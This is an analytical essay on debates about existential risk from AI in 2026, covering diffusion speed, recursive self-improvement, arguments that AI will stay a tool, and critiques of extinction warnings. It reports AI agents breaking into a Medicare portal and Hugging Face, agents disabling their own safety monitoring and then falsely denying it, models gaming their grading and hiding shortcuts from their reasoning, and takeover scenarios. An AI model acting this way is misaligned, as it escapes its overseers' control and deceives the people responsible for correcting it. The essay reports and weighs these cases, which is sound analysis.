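Adoption is slow where people cannot easily tell whether a product works. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which does not help a doctor who has not yet made the diagnosis. After such failures, hospitals and regulators have good reason to demand more testing.

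Electricity took decades to diffuse. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from simply installing it. The large gains came only after they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

This matters for existential risk because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's dangers, like its benefits, come mainly from its use rather than its development. If decades pass before AI runs power grids, banks and hospitals, faults should appear while they are still small enough to correct. The essay excludes military AI, which is a large exception.

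The evidence that AI is having slow effects is good but getting old. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours and added at most about 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity. Even the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 have changed little outside mathematics so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once people understood them.

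The forecasting panel also leans towards gradual change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts thought AI would most likely rank by 2040 with a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave this a 35 percent chance, and another 35 percent to something bigger, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans. The survey defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in their jobs. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected that agreement by 2050. These answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. Given the panel's record of underestimating AI, the true date may well be earlier.

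A more serious difficulty is that slow diffusion may delay AI's benefits much more than its dangers. A new virus can spread without the clinical trials that a new drug must pass. Two OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any customer having to adopt them first. The incident shows that AI can cause harm during development, before institutions have had a chance to adapt to its use, though the damage was too limited to show that a catastrophe could happen in the same way.

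### AI that speeds up AI research

Adoption has been much faster inside AI companies than elsewhere. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. Patel cites this figure and the findings of METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI. If better AI builds still better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, decades of invention might take only a year or two while laws and institutions change at their usual pace.

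Patel once put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away, but over about three months in 2026 came to expect AI to surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking profound questions, but replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. AI research may need the ability even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while a company mostly wants to know whether a change makes its model better, which it can often measure.

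In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but argues that a system with a narrow talent for AI research could produce successors with much broader abilities. After all, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it proved useful for many other things. The researcher Cindy Wu objected that choosing a measure that AI can't game is most of the difficulty. Patel answered that many measures would work, such as how accurately a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. This only partly answers the objection, because a system could do well on all these measures and still be unable to run a company or a government department.

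The reply that AI could recursively improve itself has become more pressing for people who worry about losing control of it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano puts the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, unless development slows.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave recursive self-improvement only a few sentences. They thought it possible, but more likely that automation would keep gradually taking over AI development, as it had for years. They returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They say they take it seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer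 can check and on open-ended ones, and cite the two rejected papers as early evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended research. They also maintain that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. Because institutions matter so much, they want to reform them and make society more resilient, rather than treat present rules as fixed.

The rejected papers are relevant to Patel's argument because the agents were attempting AI research, but they don't refute it. The test deliberately used open-ended questions, while Patel's argument depends on AI companies making much of their progress on questions with measurable answers. The second part of the answer is more convincing about economic change than about danger. Organisations may take years to hand their work over to AI, but their caution offers little protection if a system can hack, deceive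 people or copy itself.

### Why Erdil did not change his mind

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws a more cautious conclusion than Patel from much the same evidence. Patel (2026) interviewed him alongside Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed most about a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes AI research so much more efficient that progress keeps accelerating even with fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

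Erdil had expressed doubts earlier. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argued that more horsepower alone did not make the Industrial Revolution. Farming, transport, law, finance and cities all had to change as well, and very capable AI would likewise be only one part of a larger transformation. The title suggests that Erdil's timeline may have shortened since then, although the title and the 2040 date may not refer to the same thing.

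Erdil is more sceptical about the pace of AI progress than about whether the problem deserves attention. He thinks it is too early to pause AI development, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a workable plan. Even a 10 percent chance of such a drastic acceleration within three years would be enough to justify one.

### What would settle the matter

Some of the disagreement should narrow soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If 2027 ends without automated AI research, Kokotajlo's forecast will look much too early, but Patel's date of 2030 could still be right.

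Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models. If agents began to produce papers that experts would accept on many open-ended questions, that would remove the best remaining evidence for a limit. The test would be more informative if the experts also marked human papers without knowing which were which. If scores stayed low while AI went on solving famous mathematical problems, the idea of a growing chasm would look much stronger. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable predictions that AI will not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

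Productivity and working-hours figures can measure how fast AI is changing the economy, but not whether slow change keeps people safe. That depends on how much harm a system could do from inside the company that built it, before anyone else started using it. We would learn more about that from careful investigation of incidents like the one in July than from another decade of adoption statistics.

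## The view that AI will remain a tool under human control

Yann LeCun does not fear extinction from AI, though he thinks human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. He and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker believe an extremely capable machine could still be a tool, because being capable does not make a machine want to rule and engineers will build in safeguards as they go. More than a third of the AI researchers in Field's survey also expected future systems to have no goals of their own.

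### Intelligence without ambition

In an essay for the collection *Possible Minds*, Pinker distinguishes intelligence, the ability to find means to an end, from the ends themselves. He argues that people have a taste for power as well as intelligence because natural selection favoured ancestors who outdid their rivals, and that computers did not evolve this way. A machine would therefore try to dominate only if somebody gave it that goal, which in his view engineers have no reason to do.

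In The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, LeCun complains that the debate about existential risk confuses intelligence with dominance. He argues that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become its boss, because people climb hierarchies out of an urge to dominate, which is much stronger in some people than in others.

Other sceptics reject a cruder version of the concern. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviews Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979. He calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" that these systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up. He may well be right, but the argument for concern doesn't depend on that scenario. A machine could resist being switched off because it has more digits of pi to calculate, without feeling any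 resentment.

Harmful behaviour needs only a goal and enough competence to pursue it. People have driven other species to extinction without any urge to dominate them, often because they wanted the land for crops. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Problem* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. They think superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way and to pursue the wrong goals. It could do so without ambition, just as a chess program will take its opponent's queen if that helps it win.

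Pinker's distinction between being clever and wanting something is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Pinker concludes that we have no reason to expect a machine to have hostile goals, while Bostrom sees no reason to expect kind ones. Which conclusion is better depends on where the goals come from. Pinker considers evolution and deliberate design, but training is not quite either. Developers reward behaviour they like, which reinforces whatever internal tendencies produced it, but they don't write the goal down. A machine could therefore acquire a goal that no engineer had a reason to give it, though that doesn't make a dangerous goal likely.

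Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, is more hopeful because he doubts that intelligence and goals are so separate in practice. If they were, he argues, we could not regard education and knowledge as making people morally better. Perhaps a system that learns from humanity's writing will pick up some decency along with the facts. This seems plausible for language models, but it relies on a tendency to which many people are exceptions. It is also hard to reconcile with Pinker's argument, which depends on goals and intelligence being separate.

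### Understanding an instruction and caring about it

In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips, including people. Pinker (2026) calls this preposterous in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. In an earlier essay, he argues that the story requires a machine brilliant enough to overpower humanity but too stupid to see what its makers meant. He reasons that intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and balancing one aim against another.

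Language models partly support Pinker's argument. Unlike the machine in the story, which follows its instruction to the letter, a modern chatbot usually works out from context what the user wants. Anyone who still expects disaster from an AI that takes instructions too literally has to explain why such a capable system would be worse than a chatbot at understanding what people mean.

A system can understand an instruction without caring about it. A tax adviser may know exactly what legislators meant by a rule and still sell clients a way round it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of evolution, which shaped people to leave as many descendants as possible. People who know this still use contraception.

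Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation strengthens this reply. If intelligence alone doesn't make a machine want power, there is no reason to expect it to give the machine our goals, so someone has to make the machine act on its understanding of our wishes. Pinker can fairly answer that companies already do this by training models to be helpful as well as to comprehend, though whether that is enough is an engineering question.

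### Safeguards built in along the way

Pinker expects AI to develop as other technologies have, with engineers improving it in small steps, testing it before they rely on it and correcting it when it fails. LeCun compares the risk to that of air travel, which careful design and regulation have made very safe.

In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) also called for AI systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is extra training that makes an already trained language model more likely to behave well, but doesn't guarantee it. The system LeCun proposes would predict the results of each possible action, score them against an objective and choose the best plan. Built-in guardrails would rule out plans that broke certain conditions, however well they scored.

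LeCun's proposal is more serious than trusting companies to be careful, but it leaves two difficulties. A guardrail against hurting people works only if the system recognises harm correctly, including in situations its makers never thought of. And a system that searches for the best plan to reach an explicit objective is the kind that instrumental convergence describes best. LeCun's system would be more like the pi machine than a chatbot is, and he would be relying on the guardrails to contain it. The design also offers no reassurance about the language models that companies are selling now, because by LeCun's own standard their safety comes from the wrong source.

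The comparison with aircraft is fair in that flying became safe without anyone solving every problem in theory first. Engineers learned from faults, and investigators learned from crashes. The comparison is doubtful because this method would work for AI only if small failures came before large ones and resembled them. A system might instead behave well while people could still correct it and badly only afterwards.

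### The missing pathway

Two days after Jacob Coxon's warning, Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that he does not believe machines are trying to take over, or will be soon, though he thinks superintelligence will presumably exist eventually. He argues that even if a machine wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every last person, and he has never seen anyone do this with "nuance and sophistication". The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he found its account of the extinction itself weak and unconvincing. He thinks such writers underrate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

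A few weeks later, however, Marcus warned that AI would cost lives and that leaving companies to police themselves was not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

The usual answer is an analogy with chess. You can't predict which move a world champion will beat you with, because that would require playing at the champion's level, but you can be nearly certain that you will lose. People who expect to lose to a superintelligence say they likewise needn't know its plan. Bensinger and colleagues add that a weaker player can quickly become the stronger one. In Go, computers went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one.

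The answer does show that a missing story is weak evidence of safety. But chess players start with the same pieces, and a world champion with only a king can't beat a beginner who also has a queen. Humanity would start with the armies, the factories and the electricity. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, quotes Soares's fear of a machine that starts with almost no resources and ends up owning nuclear weapons. The chess analogy doesn't support the claim about starting from almost nothing, which is the part Marcus wants explained.

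Sceptics can also make the demand for a specific pathway impossible to meet, by dismissing vague warnings because they lack one and detailed warnings because they sound like science fiction. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander co-wrote, describes how AI could kill nearly everyone with biological weapons and then drones, and Pinker opens his latest essay by presenting it as absurd. Any story with that much detail is unlikely to come true exactly as written, but we can infer little from that about the total probability of all the ways AI could cause such a catastrophe.

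Marcus's objection is strongest against literal extinction. Killing everyone, including people on remote islands and in submarines, is much harder than taking permanent control of governments and industry. If existential risk includes permanent loss of control, a sceptic needs another argument against it.

### Where Pinker and Alexander part

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Pinker to a public debate on X on 20 September 2026. Pinker declined six days later in his open letter, calling such debates a spectator sport that rewards put-downs. Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker answered at great length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The quarrel is partly personal. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading the idea that worried people are paranoid and should be laughed out of the room. Pinker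 said he had attacked ideas and apologised for any offence.

Pinker and Alexander are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Pinker's letter includes a subheading that the dangers of AI "are real". Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, so he thinks survival is more likely than not. Robbins (2026) observes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, that both men call AI dangerous and want it regulated. If alignment research failed, Alexander would go further and permanently ban minds smarter than ours.

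Their most explicit disagreement is about intelligence. Pinker objects to treating it as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He says any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He says his argument doesn't depend on any more philosophical notion of intelligence.

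The record supports Alexander's view. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that in 2022 Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 failed, for example, to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that sum, and a later OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem. Alexander also points out that the models best at translation tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training for each. This is roughly what we should expect if intelligence is fairly general.

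Pinker's remark about experiment still holds. AI has had its most spectacular successes in mathematics, where a proof doesn't require experiments. A machine planning to defeat humanity would have to find out many things that nobody can deduce, such as how people would react and whether its equipment worked. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* contains an exchange with Pinker that grew out of a related argument, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Still, to be dangerous, a machine only has to be better than the people opposing it, not all-knowing, and it could run experiments if people gave it money and laboratories.

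The two men seem to differ most about what people will do. As Robbins summarises them, Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control. Both could accept that an AI with no resources would lose, and they could even agree about how intelligent it was. In Alexander's scenario, the AI wins because it makes itself so useful that people put it in charge of factories, laboratories and perhaps weapons before it turns on them.

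Pinker's safeguard exists today because no AI system could keep its own hardware running for long without people. A system that planned ahead would therefore have a reason not to kill them. But companies have an obvious commercial reason to automate the work of maintaining that hardware, and the safeguard would end if they did. It also doesn't prevent a system from taking control while keeping people alive.

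### What AI agents did in 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one case, on 18 June, an agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Korman reports that OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, in an email to Medicare's public address. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal health records.

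Korman regards the breach as a mundane security failure: an agent got into a system it should not have been able to enter, and the company was slow to tell the victim. Korman thinks the people warning of extinction make this worse, because security looks pointless if superintelligence is defined as AI that can get past any control. Korman quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote on X that anyone hoping to contain such systems through ingenuity was "going to have a bad time". The point about the definition is a good one, because real systems will be weaker than that for some time, and ordinary security will work against many of them. But a post on X is weak evidence of how a company runs its security, and a company can work on both containment and alignment.

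People who fear loss of control see the same breach as an early sign. In their view, the agent broke in because it was capable enough and its training had not made it respect the limits. It did not need to want power. A stronger agent with the same fault could do more damage. The two readings are compatible, since a fault in a weak system can be a warning about a strong one. The remaining disagreement is over whether engineers can fix the fault faster than they make the systems more powerful.

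Two further cases are harder to treat as routine. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly, but said it had no satisfying explanation. A misunderstanding could explain the weakened monitoring more easily than the false denial. But language models say false things for many reasons, and one denial doesn't prove a plan to escape control.

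Google's evidence is more encouraging. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that the company's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Pinker and LeCun would expect this of competent engineering. But the tests were artificial and covered only one model, and a system might behave differently when it has more to gain.

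The same document describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model when its reasoning mentioned shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, which could easily have passed for an improvement, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A sceptic can say that Google's engineers found the problem and drew the right lesson, as engineering is supposed to work. A worried reader can reply that the engineers had unintentionally taught a model to hide a fault, and that another company might not notice.

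In October 2026 the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

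METR, a careful outside group, thinks that today's models probably can't cause a catastrophe on their own. This supports the sceptics' view of the present much more than their view of the future. Pinker and LeCun expect people to stay safe because engineers make capable systems controllable, whereas METR attributes most of the safety to the systems' limited abilities, which companies are working to improve.

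### What would move each side

If these incidents are ordinary engineering faults, they should become rarer and milder as companies fix them, even as the agents become more capable. Pinker would have good reason to reconsider if the same faults kept returning in stronger models after several serious attempts to fix them. An agent that pursued an aim unrelated to any task it had been given, and continued after people corrected it, would be even stronger evidence against his view. LeCun could blame such failures on language models, so the fairest test of his position would be whether the guardrails hold in a capable system of his own design.

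Evidence that should reassure Alexander is harder to specify, because a system with hidden goals would also behave well in tests. Sceptics can reasonably object that this reasoning rules out good behaviour as evidence of safety. One way to address the objection is to train hidden goals into some models deliberately and test whether another team can find them. If such teams reliably found the planted goals, and then found no hidden goals in the most capable models, people who fear hidden goals should worry much less. They should also worry much less if METR judged that a system was able to cause a catastrophe but that its safeguards made one very unlikely.

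Marcus's doubt could be tested by having specialists in war, disease and infrastructure play out an attack by a superintelligence, with one team free to defend. If the defenders kept losing from realistic starting positions, the exercise would provide the pathway Marcus is looking for, though the organisers might have to keep the details secret. It is easier to monitor AI's dependence on people, which Pinker relies on. Chip factories and power stations still need human workers, and robots that could run and repair them without help would remove his main physical reason for confidence.

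## The view that extinction warnings distract from present harm and serve AI companies

Some critics focus more on the effects of extinction warnings than on whether AI could kill everyone. They argue, often in the same article, that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harm AI does now, that it helps AI companies raise money and avoid unwelcome rules, and that it comes from a narrow ideology. These claims are independent of one another, and all three could be true even if the danger is real.

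### Attention to present harms

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), the science writer Philip Ball lists fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright breaches and deepfakes that undermine democracy as dangers that need urgent legislation. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who thinks claims about existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen for such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made much the same complaint and dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks".

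*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the charge globally, arguing that when rich countries concentrate on extinction, they draw investment into the digital economy while ignoring people elsewhere who are already suffering from it. Its examples include the misinformation campaigns that Kenya experienced before large language models existed.

In Ball's best example, many reports said that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had "gone rogue". Ball prefers Melanie Mitchell's account, in which the models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking and engineers had accidentally left them a route to the internet. On that account, the cause was a company's poor security, and talk of rogue machines makes it easier to overlook who was responsible. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the models off at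 any time if they had been paying attention. This is less reassuring than he suggests, because people who fear losing control of AI expect inattention to be one of the causes.

### What the experiments found

If extinction warnings distract from present harms, people who read them should become less concerned about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

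Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how significant they would be if they happened.

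| What people rated | Effect of extinction headlines, February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | — | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two figures in the first row and the February figure in the second row remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. So the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more capable of causing ordinary harm. Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

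Only the 0.42-point fall in May fits the distraction charge. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June study found a small rise instead, which could easily be due to chance. But the June study differed from the May one in leaving out British participants and asking everyone to rate all the statements, whereas in May each person rated one of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair conclusion and slightly weaker than their title.

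The experiments also tested only part of the charge. Reading five headlines once is very different from following years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every harm highly without having to choose between them, whereas distraction matters most when space or time is scarce. An editor may have room for one story about AI, and a parliamentary committee may have time for one inquiry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds, but don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), shared visions of the future have much of their effect at this institutional level, by shaping what governments fund and regulate.

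### Newsrooms and legislatures

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language news articles that reported negative effects of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024.

| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Economic risks, such as job losses | 25.3% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
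| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

An article could count under several headings. Existential risk appeared in little more than half as many articles as discrimination did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction had displaced all other coverage. The exact shares are less reliable, because a language model sorted the articles and often disagreed with the human coders. The study also didn't measure how prominent the articles were, and it ended almost two years before the warnings of September 2026. It can't show how many articles about discrimination editors would have published if nobody had mentioned extinction.

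A comparison between outlets comes a little closer to showing whether coverage of extinction displaces coverage of present harms. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent of articles, against 6.8 percent), so displacement would predict that they covered present harms less. A companion study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found that right-leaning American outlets wrote less than left-leaning ones about economic and environmental harms (26 percent of articles, against 37 percent). But they wrote more about discrimination and toxic content (36 percent, against 25 percent), including chatbots biased against conservatives. The outlets' political preferences explain this pattern better than displacement does.

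For legislatures, the most careful analysis is in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, where Torben Swoboda and colleagues set the distraction argument out in formal steps. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation;
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks; and
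- it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, the team asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone if it existed.

They found the argument largely unsupported. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite evidence from 2023 that public interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, had held steady or grown. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, but readers can check these examples themselves.

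The examples show that legislators can attend to both kinds of risk, but not that present harms got as much attention as they would have without the extinction warnings. Interest in AI of every kind rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, so attention to discrimination could grow even if attention to extinction grew faster. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning the training data, which may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

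Politicians can also neglect present harms for reasons unrelated to extinction. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, including its measures against bias, and has since dismissed the extinction warnings.

### Warnings as advertising

Gary Marcus thinks a decade of extinction talk has made the leading AI companies wealthier and more powerful, because venture capitalists put in billions more each time somebody says AI will kill us all. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) explains that this might work because a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone also sounds worth a massive share of society's resources. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) made a similar case to the business readers of Fortune.

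Marcus and Ball both accept that the people giving the warnings are sincere, including Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, whose warnings came in September 2026. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If that is right, they have been understating their fears in public, which would be odd if they were using fear to advertise.

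Their sincerity doesn't determine the warnings' effect, however, because investors may respond to an honest warning just as they would to a cynical one. People's interests can also shape what they believe. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October, Ball argues that technology companies have promoted a myth of men so clever that nobody else can understand their creations, so successfully that the companies now seem to believe it themselves.

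Whether warnings raise investment is harder to establish than either side suggests, because a warning contains both good and bad news for investors. A fund manager who hears that a company's next model may outthink every living scientist has a reason to buy, but also a reason to sell if she hears that Congress may ban the model or that it may cause a disaster. The net effect on investment could be positive or negative, and might differ between a vague remark about AI's power and a specific call for a ban.

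Investment and alarm have grown together. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, according to the 2024 AI Index, which Swoboda and colleagues cite. They see no evidence that alarm caused the increase. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and also made people worry. That seems right for 2023, when investors could see for themselves what ChatGPT did.

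Marcus has a stronger case about the industry's origins. Fear that someone else would be careless in building powerful AI helped motivate the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic. In that sense, the warnings contributed to the race they were meant to prevent, even if they never persuaded anyone to invest.

### Regulatory capture

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and critic of the industry, thinks the warnings also help companies avoid accountability. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of marketing unreliable systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She says they are lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws, and calls this regulatory capture.

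Regulatory capture means special interests shaping what the state does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI is especially prone to it. The technology changes quickly, a few companies have most of the resources, and lawmakers who know how little they understand seek advice from experts, who often work for the companies the lawmakers are trying to regulate.

Critics use the term for two different outcomes. Gebru uses it to mean that companies police themselves and escape the law. Others share JD Vance's suspicion that large companies want strict rules to hold back smaller rivals. Evidence for one outcome may count against the other.

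On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon's post, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, as Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Musk, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were among those present. The agreement fits Gebru's version, but Trump already opposed binding rules, so the companies might well have got voluntary standards even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

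The record gives less support to the suspicion that large companies want strict rules. The bill that Newsom vetoed concerned the largest models, which small companies rarely build, and he said it could burden the state's AI companies. Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against the federal review in May, which they might have supported if they hoped fear would produce rules to protect them from competition. Other companies may have wanted something different, though, and a company can support regulation in general while opposing every particular rule.

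Swoboda and colleagues point out that powerful industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to publicise the dangers of its technology would have no reason to use such agreements.

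The comparison with tobacco has a weakness that helps Gebru's case. A cigarette maker that admits its product causes cancer invites lawsuits from people who are already ill. An AI company that warns about superintelligence in 2030 admits nothing about the chatbot it sells today. It can therefore look responsible with little legal risk, especially if it also resists liability for present harms. The charge of capture would be much stronger with evidence that companies regularly back rules for systems that don't exist yet while opposing rules for those that do. It would be weaker if the companies that warn loudest also supported binding rules that burdened them more than their rivals.

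### The origin of the idea

The best-known account of where the idea comes from is *The TESCREAL Bundle*, by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024). It traces the drive to build AGI to a group of related movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human abilities, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of this effort are rooted in the eugenics of twentieth-century Britain and America. They think racist and ableist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, the movement therefore produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while its members talk of "safety" to avoid accountability.

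The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related argument in their book *The AI Con*, which they quote in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026). They argue that people who expect AI to bring doom and people who expect it to bring utopia both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable and will turn out well if we handle it correctly. They write that the evidence for the doom scenarios is thin or even nonexistent.

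Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. It does seem too broad to explain the present dispute, since it covers both people who are racing to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it. Bender and Hanna are right that both groups expect AI to become extremely powerful. But many of those who want a ban campaign for one because they deny that such AI is inevitable.

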